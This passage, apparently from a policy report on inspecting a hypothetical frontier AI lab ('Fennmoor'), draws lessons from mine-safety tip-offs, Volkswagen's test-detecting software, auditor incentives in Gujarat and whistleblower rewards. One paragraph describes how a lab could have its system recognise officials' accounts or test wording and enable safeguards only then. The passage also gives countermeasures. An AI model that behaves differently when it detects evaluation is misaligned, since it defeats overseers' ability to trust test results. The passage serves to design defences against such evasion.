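Munich's ticket inspectors recovered only about half of what they cost. According to Avenhaus, this was partly because habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

Managers organised such warnings at Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in West Virginia where an explosion killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010. MSHA, the federal mine safety agency, found that surface staff routinely and illegally told miners underground when inspectors had arrived, which gave the miners time to fix or hide hazards. The company also changed the ventilation in areas that inspectors planned to visit. Dispatchers testified that managers had threatened them with consequences if they did not pass on the warning. In 2011 a federal court convicted the mine's former head of security of lying to investigators about the practice.

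The company also kept two sets of records. Inspectors could read the official book but never saw the production and maintenance book, which recorded some hazards that the official one left out. One was the removal of water sprays from the cutting machine that investigators said probably ignited the gas. An MSHA administrator explained in Safety+Health's *MSHA: UBB had two sets of books* that keeping a second book was legal, but leaving hazards out of the official one was not.

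Inspectors arrived at the Upper Big Branch mine unannounced, but someone could phone the miners long before the inspectors reached them. At Fennmoor, an engineer could stop a job while the inspectors were still signing in at the gate. Officials should therefore have software save a list of running jobs before inspectors set out, and later ask about any job that stopped soon after they arrived. They should also ask for the documents that engineers use in their own work, such as the schedule for booking chips. Managers can give inspectors a false schedule, but engineers need an accurate one to run 200,000 chips.

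Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests without anyone having to warn that a test was coming. About 590,000 of its diesel vehicles in the United States contained software that recognised the tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the violation notice, which lists what the software used to detect a test: the position of the steering wheel, the vehicle's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. These closely matched the conditions of the official test.

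Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen's cheating by testing cars on real roads. One car exceeded the emissions standard by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA (2015) told carmakers to expect tests under other driving conditions as well as the standard ones. In 2017 the company agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The prospect of such sums had not deterred Volkswagen, presumably because its managers thought cars that passed every official test would never arouse suspicion.

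A lab could write similar software to recognise officials' accounts, or the wording of their standard tests, and turn on safeguards that are off for its own staff. Officials could expose this by running the same tests from ordinary staff accounts, mixed in with copies of real requests, and comparing the results. Officials can repeat a fixed set of tests to track changes from month to month, but they should add new ones each time.

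### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Surprise achieves little if the auditor is willing to lie, and an auditor whom the lab chooses and pays has a reason to. The best evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must submit emissions readings by outside auditors, whom the factories hired and paid themselves. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Yet factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when doing the work at a textile plant cost the auditor about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the required readings.

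*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed the arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeated ones earned 52,500 rupees for each audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

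| Result | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Airborne-particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne-particle readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

Some false reporting continued under the new arrangement, as the last two rows show. But audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the difference came from the firms' incentives, not from hiring more honest firms.

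The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely the readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. That estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

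The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay helped. The regulator's power to punish probably mattered too, since it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of these factories in the year before the experiment. A regulator responsible for some 20,000 plants can readily close one, but a government would find it hard to close a lab it can't do without, so honest audits might do less to change that lab's behavior.

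AI labs mostly hire and pay their own auditors today, and the FRONTIER Act would let them continue. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an audit firm's accreditation. For Fennmoor, the government could collect a fixed fee, put it in a separate fund and let the inspection office choose the auditor. The fee has to cover the real cost of the work. If an audit should cost $1 million and a firm offers to do it for $300,000, officials should ask which tests the firm plans to skip.

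Two parts of the Gujarat arrangement would be hard to copy. Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, far more than could examine a frontier lab today. Rechecks work best on things that people can measure twice. A second team can recount the copies of Fennmoor's weights, but it may honestly disagree with the first about whether managers take security seriously.

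Officials can also test auditors by planting harmless faults and checking whether the auditors report them. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version by the economist Rahman. For example, officials could create 20 unauthorised accounts that lead only to dummy files. If the auditors report 15 of them, they probably miss about a quarter of similar faults, and officials can adjust the sampling figures to allow for that. As with an attack exercise, one trusted person at Fennmoor would need to know about the test.

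### Employees who report cheating

An employee who knows about a false record can lead officials to it without any sampling. Suppose eight people at Fennmoor know about a secret run, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. Officials have a 57 per cent chance of hearing from at least one of them, a better chance than 100 random checks would give them. If each person has only a 2 per cent chance of reporting, the figure drops to 15 per cent.

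But the same threat can silence all eight. Miners at Upper Big Branch had legal protection and a free, anonymous telephone line to MSHA, yet the agency received no complaints about conditions underground in about four years before the explosion. Miners testified that managers had told them they would risk their jobs by raising safety concerns. When one foreman stopped production to fix the ventilation, the company's president threatened to get rid of the whole crew.

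MSHA already had an extensive record of violations at the mine, so the silence was suspicious. Officials at Fennmoor should compare the number of complaints with the number of faults they find on their own. If they find 30 serious faults in a year and no employee has reported any of them, staff are probably afraid to speak or don't know whom to tell. The reporting line should go to the inspection office, and employees should be able to reach it from their own phones without using the lab's network.

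A reward can offset some of the whistleblower's risk. Under the False Claims Act, which MORSECORP's head of security used, a successful whistleblower normally receives 15 to 30 per cent of the money the government recovers. This works badly when the government depends on the lab, because if it waives the penalty, the whistleblower gets nothing. It would do better to promise a fixed sum from a separate fund, payable once officials have confirmed the report. The sum would have to be large, since an engineer at a leading lab may own shares worth millions that a scandal could wipe out. A large reward also tempts people to invent stories or to wait until the wrongdoing grows, so the fund should pay most for early reports with evidence that officials can check, and nothing to whoever planned the deception.

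### What the checks cost

The checks take little of the lab's staff time. If each of 450 monthly checks takes an engineer half an hour, Fennmoor loses 225 hours a month, the work of fewer than two of its 4,000 employees. The government has more reason to save staff time, because it has only 12 resident officials.

Stopping a hall of 6,000 chips for two hours wastes $24,000 if a chip-hour costs $2, but holding up a commercial release for one day costs about $3.3 million if a month's delay costs $100 million. Officials should inspect systems while they are running whenever they can, and deal first with any question that is holding up a release.

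More checks also produce more false alarms. If 1 per cent of checks on honest records wrongly suggest fraud, 450 checks a month will raise four or five false alarms. That is tolerable if a false alarm leads to a conversation, but not if it triggers a huge fine. The contract should reserve its largest penalties for deliberate falsification that officials can prove to an arbitrator.

The most serious drawback is hostility, which can stop labs from reporting problems voluntarily. Australia might never have discovered the intrusion into its Medicare portal if OpenAI had not sent an email. Suppose Fennmoor discovers an accidental fault that would bring a $50 million penalty if officials found it, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance they will. Its expected loss from staying silent is $5 million, so a lab that cares only about money will stay silent if reporting the fault would cost more than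 that. The government should charge much less, or nothing, for an accident the lab reports promptly. It should give no discount once officials have begun asking about the subject, or the lab could hide every fault until someone came close to finding it.
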